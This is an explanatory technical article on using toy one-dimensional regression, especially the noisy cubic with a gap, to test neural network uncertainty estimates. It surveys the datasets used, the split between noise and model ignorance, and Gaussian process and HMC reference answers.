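# Toy one-dimensional regression as a test of neural network uncertainty

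## What does the toy regression test ask, and how is its plot read?

Toy one-dimensional regression is a small experiment for checking the uncertainty estimates of neural networks. Regression means predicting a number from other numbers, in this case one output y from one input x. The experimenter picks a curve, takes a few points on it, adds random noise of a chosen size, and trains a network on the result. The network then predicts a curve with an error band, a shaded region that usually extends two or three standard deviations to each side. Because the experimenter chose the curve and the noise, anyone can compare the band with both.

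Gurevich and Stuke (2019) drew a typical plot in *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks*. They spread 20 inputs over two intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. For each input x, they drew an output from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean x³ and standard deviation 3. No training points lie between −2 and 2. This is the gap, an interval with few or no training points between two intervals that have them. Filled circles mark the samples, a solid line shows the true cubic, and a dashed line shows the prediction. For some of the methods, the plot also shows two bands around the dashed line. The darker band extends three standard deviations of the noise in each direction, and the lighter band extends three standard deviations of the prediction's total uncertainty.

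### Noise and ignorance

Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter in the outputs that would remain even for someone who knew the true function. Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the true function, which more data in the right place would reduce. Someone who knows the cubic formula still cannot predict a measurement at x = 3 more closely than 27, give or take 3. At x = 0, noise is still the only source of uncertainty for that person, but the network's prediction is also subject to model ignorance because its nearest measurement is two units away.

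The right next step depends on whether ignorance or noise dominates the uncertainty. More data reduces ignorance but not noise, which calls for a better instrument or a wider safety margin. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, list the decisions that depend on uncertainty estimates: whether to refer a case to a human expert, order more tests, collect data, or trust an output. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, motivated their work with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. A high uncertainty estimate might have led to a better decision.

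Failing to separate model ignorance from noise can measurably worsen a model's predictions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs to measure next. In one toy problem, the data formed three clusters, and the noise was strongest in the middle of the central cluster, where points were already plentiful. Total uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to where new points would help, while model ignorance was high in the sparse stretches between the clusters. After 150 rounds of data collection, choosing by ignorance gave an average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for choosing by total uncertainty. On a second toy problem, where the two quantities rose and fell together, the choice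 made no real difference.

The words "in the right place" matter in the definition of ignorance. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as what enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some ignorance remains however much data one collects from the distribution on which a model runs, yet disappears with one sample from elsewhere. The gap is somewhat similar. Ten thousand more points between 2 and 4 would barely constrain a flexible model at x = 0, while a single point at 0 would constrain it a lot.

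Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues note that no definition is universally accepted. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), argue that neither notion is absolute, because adding input variables can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in detail. A toy test mostly avoids this problem because its noise comes from a random number generator whose internal state the network never receives, so the noise is aleatoric for every method being compared.

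### How the two add up

The usual notation comes from Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the output) instead of a single value for each. The prior is this distribution before any data are observed; Kendall and Gal give a standard Gaussian as an example. The posterior is the distribution after the data are observed, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data given the weights. Each setting w of the weights defines a candidate curve, and the posterior puts most of the probability on curves that are plausible under the prior and pass close to the data points.

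The variance of a new output y at input x then splits in two, by an identity called the law of total variance:

Var[y|x] = E_w[Var(y|x,w)] + Var_w[E(y|x,w)]

The first term, the data noise, is the noise variance each candidate curve assigns at x, averaged over the posterior. The second, the model ignorance, is the variance of the values the candidates predict at x. To prove this, we write the difference between y and the overall mean as the difference between y and one candidate's mean plus the difference between that candidate's mean and the overall mean. We then square the sum and average. The cross term vanishes because y deviates from each candidate's own mean by zero on average.

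Suppose only two candidates remain plausible given the cubic data, and they are equally probable. Both assign a noise variance of 9. At x = 3 both predict 27, so the second term, the variance of the predictions, is zero. The total variance is then 9, and a band of three standard deviations extends 9 units above and below the mean. At x = 0 one predicts −4 and the other +4, so the variance of the predictions is 16, the total is 25, and the band extends 15 units each way. In Gurevich and Stuke's shading, the darker band would keep a half-width of 9 throughout, and the lighter one would widen from 9 to 15 in the gap.

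A real network has too many candidate weight settings to enumerate, so the software draws some of them and estimates both terms with sample averages. Kendall and Gal point out that the ignorance term disappears when all the draws give the same prediction. This happens with an ordinary network, which has only one setting to draw.

A total band can hide a fair amount of ignorance wherever noise is large, because variances add and standard deviations do not. If the noise has standard deviation 3 and the ignorance has standard deviation 1, the total is about 3.16, so ignorance widens the band by only about 5 percent, which is too little to see on a plot. Disagreement about the noise itself does not show up either. If half the candidates put the noise variance at 1 and the other half at 17, the first term is again 9, and neither term reflects their disagreement, although it is certainly a kind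 of ignorance.

### Three expectations

Where there are data, the band should match the known noise. In the cubic example, the darker band should reach 9 units each way, and the lighter one should lie very slightly outside it, since a handful of noisy points on each side cannot determine the curve exactly. Counting how many points fall inside the band is a weak check. Three standard deviations cover 99.7 percent of a Gaussian, so among 20 points an average of about 0.05 should fall outside, and a band twice as wide as it should be would pass just as well. It is better to compare widths directly, as *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), which still uses the cubic, does in a separate panel that compares the estimated standard deviation with the true one at every input.

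The band should also widen in the gap and beyond the outermost data. Model ignorance that is larger inside the gap than at the data on either side is called in-between uncertainty. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested for it in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, using data with a gap from −0.5 to 0.5. They found it in two Bayesian reference methods but not in Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of a network at prediction time and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. The dropout band stayed at roughly the same width across the whole range.

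Widening in the gap is a separate requirement from covering the true curve. The cubic runs from −8 to 8 across its gap, and a straight line joining those two ends stays within about 3.1 units of it. A network that drew this line with a constant band of 9 units each way would cover the true curve everywhere in the gap without showing any extra uncertainty there. That coverage would be luck, because the 20 points could not show that the curve stays close to the line.

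It is harder to say how much the band should widen, because that depends on assumptions as well as data. Haußmann and colleagues fitted four methods to the same one-dimensional problem. The bands were similar inside the training range but visibly different outside it. When the test included points from outside that range, no method's intervals kept their stated coverage.

The last expectation is that the widening is attributed to ignorance rather than noise. A network with an output for the noise variance may happen to produce large values in the gap, where no data constrain that output. The total band then looks right, but anyone who takes the uncertainty there to be noise would wrongly conclude that measuring in the gap is pointless, when it is the most useful thing to do. A plot with a single band cannot reveal this mistake. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*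 plots one estimated standard deviation for both kinds of uncertainty, and its caption attributes the width to noise in the noisy region and to ignorance outside the training range. The experimenter can make that distinction by knowing where the data are, but a user often lacks this knowledge.

A doctoral thesis, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), avoids the ambiguity by plotting three rows per method. The top row shows the prediction with its total uncertainty band, the middle row shows the estimated noise against the true noise, and the bottom row shows the ignorance next to a dashed curve that rises where training points are sparse. The dashed curve is only a stand-in because, as the thesis acknowledges, ignorance has no explicit ground truth, unlike noise.

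Uncertainty bands in different plots don't always show the same quantity. Some authors draw two standard deviations, some three, and some a 95 percent interval. A more serious difference is that a band can describe either the next noisy measurement or only the underlying curve. Djupskås and colleagues typically left observation noise out of their Bayesian network's predictions to focus on uncertainty from lack of knowledge. When they raised the noise, the other two methods' bands widened in the data region, while the Bayesian network's hardly changed. Much of this difference may come from how the band was drawn, rather than from a failure of the network to account for noise.

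### Why one input

With one input, a single plot can show the data, the true function, the prediction and the uncertainty band at every x. This is no longer possible with eight inputs, as Lorsung (2021) illustrates in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* with a real dataset on the strength of concrete. The experimenter removed the middle third of the training data along the cement variable. A plot of the predictions against cement clearly shows the extra uncertainty in the gap, but the reader has to know already to look at that variable. When the same predictions are plotted against water, some points are uncertain, but they form no visible pattern that would lead a reader to the gap.

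Real data also lack a known noise level, which the designer of a toy problem chooses. Small problems also allow reference answers that large ones do not. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and regression with it has an exact solution when the noise is Gaussian. For 20 points, the calculation involves a 20-by-20 matrix. For neural networks, the reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior given enough samples. Each HMC step needs several passes over the full dataset, which is practical for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units but takes too much computation for large networks. These references are practical mainly because the dataset and network are small, rather than because there is only one input, but the three tend to occur together.

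The same qualities make the exercise useful for teaching. In *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) has students fit a noisy sine curve with one standard network and with a group of five, plot the two uncertainties separately, then extend the plot beyond the training range. He warns that some students are puzzled when inputs far from the data get low uncertainty, which happens because the models are imperfect. A programming tutorial from Posit, a maker of data-analysis software, draws noise as a band and ignorance as 100 separate lines, perhaps the most literal picture of the second term in the law of total variance.

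### The methods under test

Direct regression trains a network to output one number per input by minimising squared error. It gives a curve with no uncertainty band, so it serves as the baseline.

A maximum-likelihood Gaussian network outputs a mean and a variance for each input. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the model assigns to the observed output. The network has a noise term but no ignorance term, because it has only one setting of the weights.

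Bayesian neural networks have both. Their exact posterior can be computed only for small networks, so most methods called Bayesian neural networks approximate it, and they differ in what they simplify.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random initializations. The spread of their predictions replaces the second term, so there is no need to compute a posterior.

Evidential regression uses a single network that outputs the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. Both data noise and model uncertainty are calculated from those parameters. Gurevich and Stuke's method has the same kind of outputs, but they classify it as a method that captures only data noise.

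## Which datasets are used, and what does each one test?

The best-known toy dataset comes from *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, in which Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) introduced a fast approximation to the posterior of a Bayesian network. They took most of their evidence from ten real datasets, but to examine the predictions more closely, they also drew 20 inputs uniformly at random between −4 and 4 and set y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 100 units by their own method, by an older form of variational inference (which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation), and by ordinary backpropagation. They used a run of HMC with 30,000 samples as the reference.

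They judged how close each method came to HMC from plots with bands of three standard deviations. Their own method and ordinary backpropagation came much closer than variational inference. They did not try to separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. Model uncertainty seems to have played little part in the comparison, since ordinary backpropagation did well without representing it. They used active learning on nine of the real datasets to check their posterior variances.

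The original cubic dataset has no interior gap either, except by chance. Its 20 points fall uniformly on a range of 8 units, so the widest distance between neighbours averages about 1.4 units. A smooth curve is unlikely to change unexpectedly over that distance, especially by enough to notice under noise with a standard deviation of 3.

### How the gap came in

Toy data with a gap go back to at least 2015. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues point to a plot showing in-between uncertainty in a 2015 workshop paper by David Duvenaud and Ryan Adams. The three-cluster problem that Depeweg and colleagues used for active learning in 2017 also had few points between its clusters.

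Gurevich and Stuke used the 2015 cubic task but left the middle of the input range empty. They kept the same curve, noise, number of points and network size. They used the task for a different purpose, to compare six methods, including probabilistic backpropagation, by the kind of uncertainty each one captured.

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compares ten methods with HMC on two synthetic datasets. The first is a flattened cubic, y = 0.1x³, with 80 training points on either side of an empty gap from −1 to 1. The second follows y = −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) and has 80 points in the outer intervals and two more in the 4 units between them. The prior suits the second curve better. The flattened cubic only moves from −0.1 to 0.1 across its gap, so a posterior that allows for large bends there is more uncertain than the curve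 warrants. The second curve rises to about 0.3 in its gap and then falls to about −2.4, so wide uncertainty is appropriate. Yao and colleagues use this contrast in an argument about misleading scores.

Foong and colleagues used a simpler dataset, a noisy sine with points in two separate clusters, to test whether uncertainty rises between them. They give neither the input ranges nor the number of points, so a reader can run a similar test but cannot reproduce the exact plot. To find out where a failure comes from, they compared the approximate methods with HMC on the same network and with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. If uncertainty rises in the gap under those two references but not under an approximation, the approximation is at fault.

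Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) kept the full range and tested extrapolation instead. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, they trained on inputs from −4 to 4 and showed predictions from −6 to 6. This is a hard test of the mean prediction, because the cubic rises from 64 at x = 4 to 216 at x = 6, far more than it changes across Gurevich and Stuke's gap.

### Noise that changes with the input

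Most of the datasets so far have the same amount of noise everywhere, so they can't show whether a model can learn noise that varies with the input. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) uses an example that does vary the noise, taken from Detlefsen and colleagues (2019): y = x sin(x) + xξ₁ + ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. If the two are independent, the total noise has standard deviation 0.3√(1 + x²), which is 0.3 at x = 0 and about 1.24 at x = 4. The same paper also uses a sine with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) to test whether a maximum-likelihood Gaussian network can fit the curve at all.

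The noise can also change abruptly. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021), which presents a software library for assessing uncertainty estimates, divides the range from −10 to 10 into four equal intervals with noise standard deviations of 1, 0.01, 1.5 and 0.5. At x = 0, the noise standard deviation jumps 150-fold. An ordinary network's variance output is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump.

Gurevich and Stuke added outliers to a second dataset of 400 points. Its noise is largest in the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and falls to about 0.04 at the edges. Each point has a 5 percent chance of being an outlier, drawn from between −4 and 16, while the true curve stays between −1 and 1. This tests whether a few outliers inflate the noise estimate for the other points.

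Varying noise can also make a plot harder to interpret. *MP-GELU Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) uses 100 points between −0.5 and 0.5 and tests as far as ±1. The noise is zero in the centre and grows towards both edges, where its standard deviation reaches 0.48. A noise output that continued this trend beyond the edges would produce a total band similar to the paper's, although the paper treats the higher variance there as a sign of model ignorance.

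*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* uses Noisy Sine, a benchmark that combines varying noise with gaps in the data. The curve is sin(x) + 0.05x. Dense stretches with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 alternate with noisier stretches at 0.25 and with stretches that have no data. This is probably the most complete test of the group, but the noisier stretches have half as many points, so noise and uncertainty from limited data increase together there. Depeweg and colleagues had avoided this by making the noise strongest where points were plentiful.

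*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses a cubic with noise only for inputs between −2 and 2. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 at −2 to 20 at 2. Training inputs cover the whole range from −4 to 4, so the dataset tests uncertainty from missing data only outside that range. The paper's other one-dimensional problems include y = ±√x, where every positive input has two correct answers. Their mean is zero, a value that almost never occurs in the data, so no band around a single curve describes the data well.

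| Dataset | Function | Noise (standard deviation) | Training inputs | Gap | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Lobato and Adams | x³ | 3 | 20 on [−4, 4] | None | Closeness to HMC |
| Gurevich and Stuke | x³ | 3 | 20 on [−4, −2] and [2, 4] | Empty, 4 wide | Whether ignorance grows between data while noise stays constant |
| Yao and colleagues, first | 0.1x³ | 0.5 | 80 on [−4, −1] and [1, 4] | Empty, 2 wide | Closeness to HMC when the prior is too flexible |
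| Yao and colleagues, second | −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) | 0.2 | 80 on [−6, −2] and [2, 6], 2 between | Nearly empty, 4 wide | Closeness to HMC when the prior suits the curve |
| Foong and colleagues | Sine | 0.1 | Two clusters | Empty | In-between uncertainty |
| Amini and colleagues | x³ | 3 or 1.73 | [−4, 4] | None | Constant noise; ignorance in extrapolation |
| *Uncertainty Toolbox* | sin(x/2) + x cos(0.8x) | 1, 0.01, 1.5, 0.5 by quarter | [−10, 10] | None | Whether the noise estimate follows abrupt changes |
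| *MP-GELU Bayesian Neural Networks* | sin(2x) cos(7x) | Size of sin(x) | 100 on [−0.5, 0.5] | None | Varying noise; total uncertainty in extrapolation |
| Noisy Sine | sin(x) + 0.05x | 0.05 or 0.25 by stretch | Alternating stretches | Several, empty | Both uncertainties, separately |
| 2026 cubic | x³ | 0 to 20 on [−2, 2], otherwise 0 | [−4, 4] | None | Varying noise; total uncertainty in extrapolation |

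### What the design decides

An interior gap and the region beyond the data are separate tests, and a method can pass one and fail the other. Straight-line regression is an example. Suppose we fit a line to 20 points spread evenly over the two intervals of Gurevich and Stuke's cubic, with a known noise standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of the line's height is then about 1.48 beyond the data at x = 6, 0.94 among the data at x = 3, and 0.67 in the middle of the gap at x = 0. The band widens beyond the data, as it should, but it is narrowest in the gap. The failure would not be visible in a plot that shows only extrapolation.

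The more points a dataset has, the more it tests a model's estimate of the noise rather than its uncertainty about the curve. With 20 points, even someone who knew the true curve could only estimate a constant noise level to within about 16 percent, so an estimate of 2.6 where the truth is 3 is no evidence of a fault. With 1,000 points the margin is about 2 percent, and the same estimate would be plainly wrong. But where points are that dense, there is hardly any uncertainty about the curve left to measure. Gurevich and Stuke found it negligible in their 400-point dataset. A large dataset with a gap can test both, because the many points allow a precise estimate of the noise while the curve inside the gap remains uncertain.

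Two of the three Bayesian methods in Gurevich and Stuke's comparison learn one noise level for all inputs. Any of the datasets with varying noise would expose this limitation, but the cubic cannot because its noise is constant.

Some experimenters give the model the true noise level. Yao and colleagues did this for every method and disabled the components that would otherwise have learned it. Foong and colleagues also fixed the noise at its true value, and they left it out of the uncertainty bands they plotted. These tests measure only the model's uncertainty about the underlying curve. This is reasonable for comparing approximations to the posterior, because a bad noise estimate can't affect the results. But it also hides a common failure, in which a network fits the curve poorly and overestimates the noise to account for the misfit. In the 2015 experiment, by contrast, probabilistic backpropagation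 had to estimate the noise level from the 20 points.

A single plot also doesn't show how much the result depends on chance. Yao and colleagues ran each method from 20 random starting points and kept the run with the highest log-likelihood on validation data, which was held back from training. On the flattened cubic, the validation points come from the same two intervals as the training points, so this selection favors runs that fit well there, regardless of how they behave in the gap. Runs can differ a lot. For one method on the second dataset, they report an average 95 percent interval width of 6.57, plus or minus 12.74. With only 20 training points, a new draw of the data could also change the result, so it would be good practice to show several draws.

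### One cubic, two noise levels

Hernández-Lobato and Adams wrote the cubic's noise as N(0, 9), where 9 is the variance, so the standard deviation is 3. Amini and colleagues wrote N(0, 3) and called their setup identical to the earlier one. If their 3 is a standard deviation, the noise does match, but the notation conflicts with their paper's own formulas, which put the variance second. If it is a variance, the notation is consistent, but the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73, and the setups differ. This slip is easy to make because mathematical texts usually give the variance, while the random-number functions in the Python libraries NumPy and PyTorch take the standard deviation.

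Current software differs on whether the noise has a variance of 3 or a standard deviation of 3. *Transformation Comparison* (2026), a notebook for the Python uncertainty library probly, sets the variance to 3, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73. *Deep Evidential Regression on a Toy Example*, a tutorial for the TorchUncertainty library, does not state the noise level, but its results indicate a standard deviation of 3. The typical (root-mean-square) error on the test data is 3.02, close to what a good fit would leave with that noise. With the smaller noise, a good fit would leave an error of about 1.73.

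The difference is large enough to mislead a reader who compares plots or scores. A correct band of three standard deviations extends 9 units above and below the mean under one reading and 5.2 under the other. Drawing two standard deviations instead of three, as probly does, shrinks the second band to about 3.5.

The noise level also affects the scores. A perfect model has an average negative log-likelihood of about 2.52 when the standard deviation of the noise is 3 and about 1.97 when it is 1.73. The smaller noise alone lowers the score by 0.55. By comparison, the best and worst of the three methods that Amini and colleagues tested on Boston house prices differ by 0.11.

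Writing the noise variance as a square makes the standard deviation clear. Gurevich and Stuke write it as 3², and *Uncertainty Toolbox* does the same for its four noise levels. Yao and colleagues write N(0, 0.25) and N(0, 0.04), which mean standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 under the usual convention, but a programmer could easily enter 0.25 and 0.04 as the standard deviations.

### How the cubic became standard

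The cubic spread because researchers wanted their results to be comparable with earlier papers. Amini and colleagues cite both the 2015 paper and the 2017 paper on deep ensembles as the source of their setup, and the TorchUncertainty tutorial describes its data as the same as theirs. But Amini and colleagues used three hidden layers instead of one, and they trained on batches of 128 points, which suggests a training set much larger than 20. TorchUncertainty includes the cubic as a built-in dataset, and its tutorial draws 1,000 training points. The tutorial plots only epistemic uncertainty, in nested bands up to four standard deviations.

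probly's notebook departs further from the original. It draws 256 points and gives the network x² as a second input alongside x. The network has just two hidden units, where the 2015 network had 100, so a poor fit may say more about its size than about the uncertainty method. The notebook adds the known noise to the bands of every method except evidential regression, which estimates its own. It uses one random seed, and it states that it is a sanity check and not a benchmark.

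lightning-uq-box's *Mean Variance Estimation*, a tutorial on maximum-likelihood Gaussian networks, uses a built-in toy dataset with varying noise instead of the cubic. The tutorial has two sets of test inputs. The first contains fresh noisy points from the same distribution as the training data and is used to calculate the calibration scores. The second follows the noise-free curve past both ends of the training range and is used only for the plot. A network could therefore be badly overconfident outside the training range and still get a good score, with the problem visible only in the plot.

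## What would a correct answer look like in the gap?

A toy dataset has a known noise level but no single correct level of uncertainty about the underlying curve. How unsure someone should be about the curve between two groups of points depends on which curves they considered plausible before seeing the data. Two people with different assumptions can correctly calculate uncertainty bands of different widths from the same points.

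For example, suppose we measure a function at two points, x = −1 and x = 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), and want to know its value at x = 0.

### Two points and a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the heights of the function at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. Here the prior mean is zero, and the rest of the prior is a kernel, a formula for the covariance between the heights at two inputs. The kernel "encodes our assumptions about the function", as Rasmussen and Williams (2006) write in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

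k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2L²))

Since k(x, x) = 1, the standard deviation before any data is 1 everywhere. L is the length-scale, which *Regression*, another chapter of the same book, describes as roughly how far one has to move along x before the function can change significantly. The chapter also pictures the posterior as the functions left after drawing many from the prior and throwing away those that disagree with the data. Their spread at x = 0 is the model ignorance there.

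There is no need to draw anything, because the answer has a formula. Let a be the covariance between the height at 0 and the height at either data point, and let b be the covariance between the heights at the two data points:

a = exp(−1/(2L²)),  b = exp(−2/L²)

By symmetry, only the sum of the two measured outputs tells us anything about the height at 0. The covariance between this sum and f(0) is 2a. The variance of the sum is 2 + 2b from the function plus 0.02 from the noise, or 2(1.01 + b). Observing one Gaussian variable lowers the variance of another by their squared covariance divided by the variance of the observed one, so

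Var f(0) = 1 − (2a)² / (2(1.01 + b)) = 1 − 2a² / (1.01 + b)

For L = 1, a is 0.607 and b is 0.135. The variance in the gap is 1 − 0.736/1.145 = 0.358, and the standard deviation is 0.60. For L = 2, a is 0.882 and b is 0.607, which gives a variance of 0.036 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Doubling the length-scale therefore cuts the standard deviation in the gap by about two thirds, while at the data points it stays at 0.10.

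The measured outputs don't appear in the formula, so once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the width of the band depends only on the positions of the inputs. In practice, people often choose L to fit the outputs, but two points constrain it very little.

More data at the edges would hardly reduce the uncertainty in the gap either. A hundred measurements at each of the two inputs would be equivalent to one measurement at each with a noise variance of 0.0001, and for L = 1 the standard deviation at x = 0 would only fall from 0.598 to 0.593. The vertical scale of the prior matters much more. If the prior standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the standard deviation at x = 0 nearly doubles, to 1.19, while at the data it is still 0.10.

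### The same points and a straight line

Now suppose the function is a straight line, f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with independent standard normal priors on the intercept and slope. *Regression* uses the same prior in its introductory example. The posterior precision (the inverse of the covariance matrix) is the prior precision plus a contribution from each data point, divided by the noise variance. The contributions involve the sums of 1, x and x² over the data, which are 2, 0 and 2. The zero means that the intercept and slope stay independent. Each has precision 1 + 2/0.01 = 201, so

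Var f(x) = (1 + x²) / 201

The standard deviation is 0.07 at x = 0, 0.10 at the data points and 0.22 at x = 3. The band is narrowest in the middle of the gap because the height of a line at 0 is the average of its heights at −1 and 1. The readings at those two points each have a standard deviation of 0.1, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.07.

This calculation involves no approximation, so exact Bayesian inference can be most certain in the middle of a gap. This is not overconfidence if the function really is a line. A Gaussian process can behave the same way. With a length-scale of L = 10, the standard deviation is 0.07 at x = 0 and 0.09 at the data. The standard deviation becomes lower in the middle of the gap than at the data at a length-scale of about 3.3, when the function can no longer bend much within a gap of 2 units.

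D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a more extreme case. Only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. Data from a limited range are enough to identify the true one, so no uncertainty remains, even far from the data.

The cubic task with 20 points and a gap shows the same dependence. A straight line fitted to those inputs was most certain in the middle of the gap. Someone who knew the curve was a cubic, but knew nothing about its coefficients, would have a standard deviation for the curve of 1.00 at x = 3 and 1.77 at x = 0, so the band widens only moderately. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brings the totals to 3.16 and 3.48, a difference that is easy to miss on a plot. A network that doesn't assume the curve is a polynomial should be less certain than this.

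### Sampling the posterior

For a neural network, the prior is on the weights, and the posterior has no short formula. The usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. HMC gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps using the gradient of the log posterior, and proposes the end point as the next sample. It then accepts or rejects the proposal to correct for the error from taking steps of finite size.

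HMC runs have to be long. Yao and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations of 100 steps each, discarded the first 40,000 iterations, and kept every twentieth sample from the rest. Getting 500 samples for a network with 50 hidden units took about 5 million gradient calculations. A modern image classifier needs far more computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 of Google's specialised AI chips, and their run on the CIFAR-10 image dataset took as much computation as over 60 million training passes through the data.

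A user also has to judge whether the run was long enough, and can check by starting several chains from different places and comparing them. Izmailov and colleagues did this with two chains on a toy problem with 120 points in three intervals, separated by gaps of 12 and 4 units. The chains gave almost identical predictions, with high uncertainty away from the data. On the larger networks, the chains mostly agreed about predictions but clearly disagreed about some of the weights. That is probably acceptable here because the error band depends only on the predictions. Agreement doesn't prove that the run was long enough, though, because all the chains could miss the same region.

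### Networks of infinite width

The other reference avoids sampling. In a network with one hidden layer of H units, the output is a bias plus a sum of H terms, one per unit. Under the prior, these terms are independent and have the same distribution. If the variance of each output weight is proportional to 1/H, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as H grows. The outputs at several inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends on the weight variances and on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies.

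Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived the equivalence for deeper networks, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved it for layers that widen at the same time. The 2018 proof assumes independent Gaussian weights with suitably scaled variances, and an activation function that grows no faster than linearly. The standard argument fails for priors with unbounded variance, which *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) treats.

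These results are about the prior, but an error band comes from the posterior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that the network's exact posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process, under conditions that regression with Gaussian noise meets.

The two-point example can now be repeated for a neural network. D'Angelo and Henning list the kernel for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With one hidden layer, and with all the variances in that formula set to 1, the prior variance is 1.5 at x = 0 and 2 at either data point. The covariance is 1.534 between the height at 0 and the height at a data point, and 1.318 between the two data points. The earlier formula becomes

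Var f(0) = 1.5 − 2 × 1.534² / (2.01 + 1.318) = 0.086

The standard deviation is 0.29. It rises to 1.00 if the standard deviation of the weights is doubled in both layers and the biases are unchanged.

| Prior | Standard deviation at x = 0 | At the data points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, L = 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian process, L = 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian process, L = 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
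| Straight line | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| The same network, weights twice as large | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Every row is an exact answer for the same two measurements. The values at x = 0 differ by a factor of 14, but the rows would look almost the same in a plot of the region near the data.

The calculation takes little compute for a small dataset, but it assumes infinite width. Hron and colleagues show that in this limit the posterior of the hidden-layer weights is the same as their prior. The data change the function as a whole without noticeably moving any individual hidden weight. The limit leaves out a finite network's ability to adapt its hidden units to the task.

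### How closely the two references agree

Matthews and colleagues compared finite networks with the Gaussian process on six small datasets. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and the sampler combined HMC with a second method. The results agreed closely on five datasets, including both one-dimensional ones. For one of those two, which had 100 points, sampling the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds. The finite network predicted significantly better on the remaining dataset, which covered the drag of yacht hulls and had six inputs, the most in the comparison.

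In another comparison, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) placed two clusters of points, with a gap between them, in a two-dimensional input space and used a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. They reported in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the HMC and Gaussian process posteriors were "almost indistinguishable", and both were markedly more uncertain between the clusters than at them. The two posteriors also agreed closely with two hidden layers. The researchers did not extend the comparison to deeper networks because they had trouble making sure that HMC had converged in them.

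Hron and colleagues drew 2 million networks from the prior and kept each one with a probability that depended on how well it fitted a small one-dimensional dataset. The accepted networks are exact samples from the posterior, so this method has no convergence problem. Only 3,187 networks were accepted at a width of 1 and 8,596 at a width of 1,000, so the method quickly becomes impractical with more data. As the width grew, the posterior mean and variance approached those of the Gaussian process until they were indistinguishable.

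I would trust either reference on a one-dimensional toy problem with a shallow network of 50 or more units, provided the weight variances are scaled as the theory requires. Their agreement is evidence that the posterior was calculated correctly, but not that the prior was sensible, because both use the same prior.

### Does a good method have to widen in the gap?

Uncertainty should widen in the gap only if the prior is flexible enough that functions which agree at the data on both sides can still differ in between. Papers often treat widening as a requirement for any good method, usually without stating this premise. The straight line is a counterexample to that general requirement.

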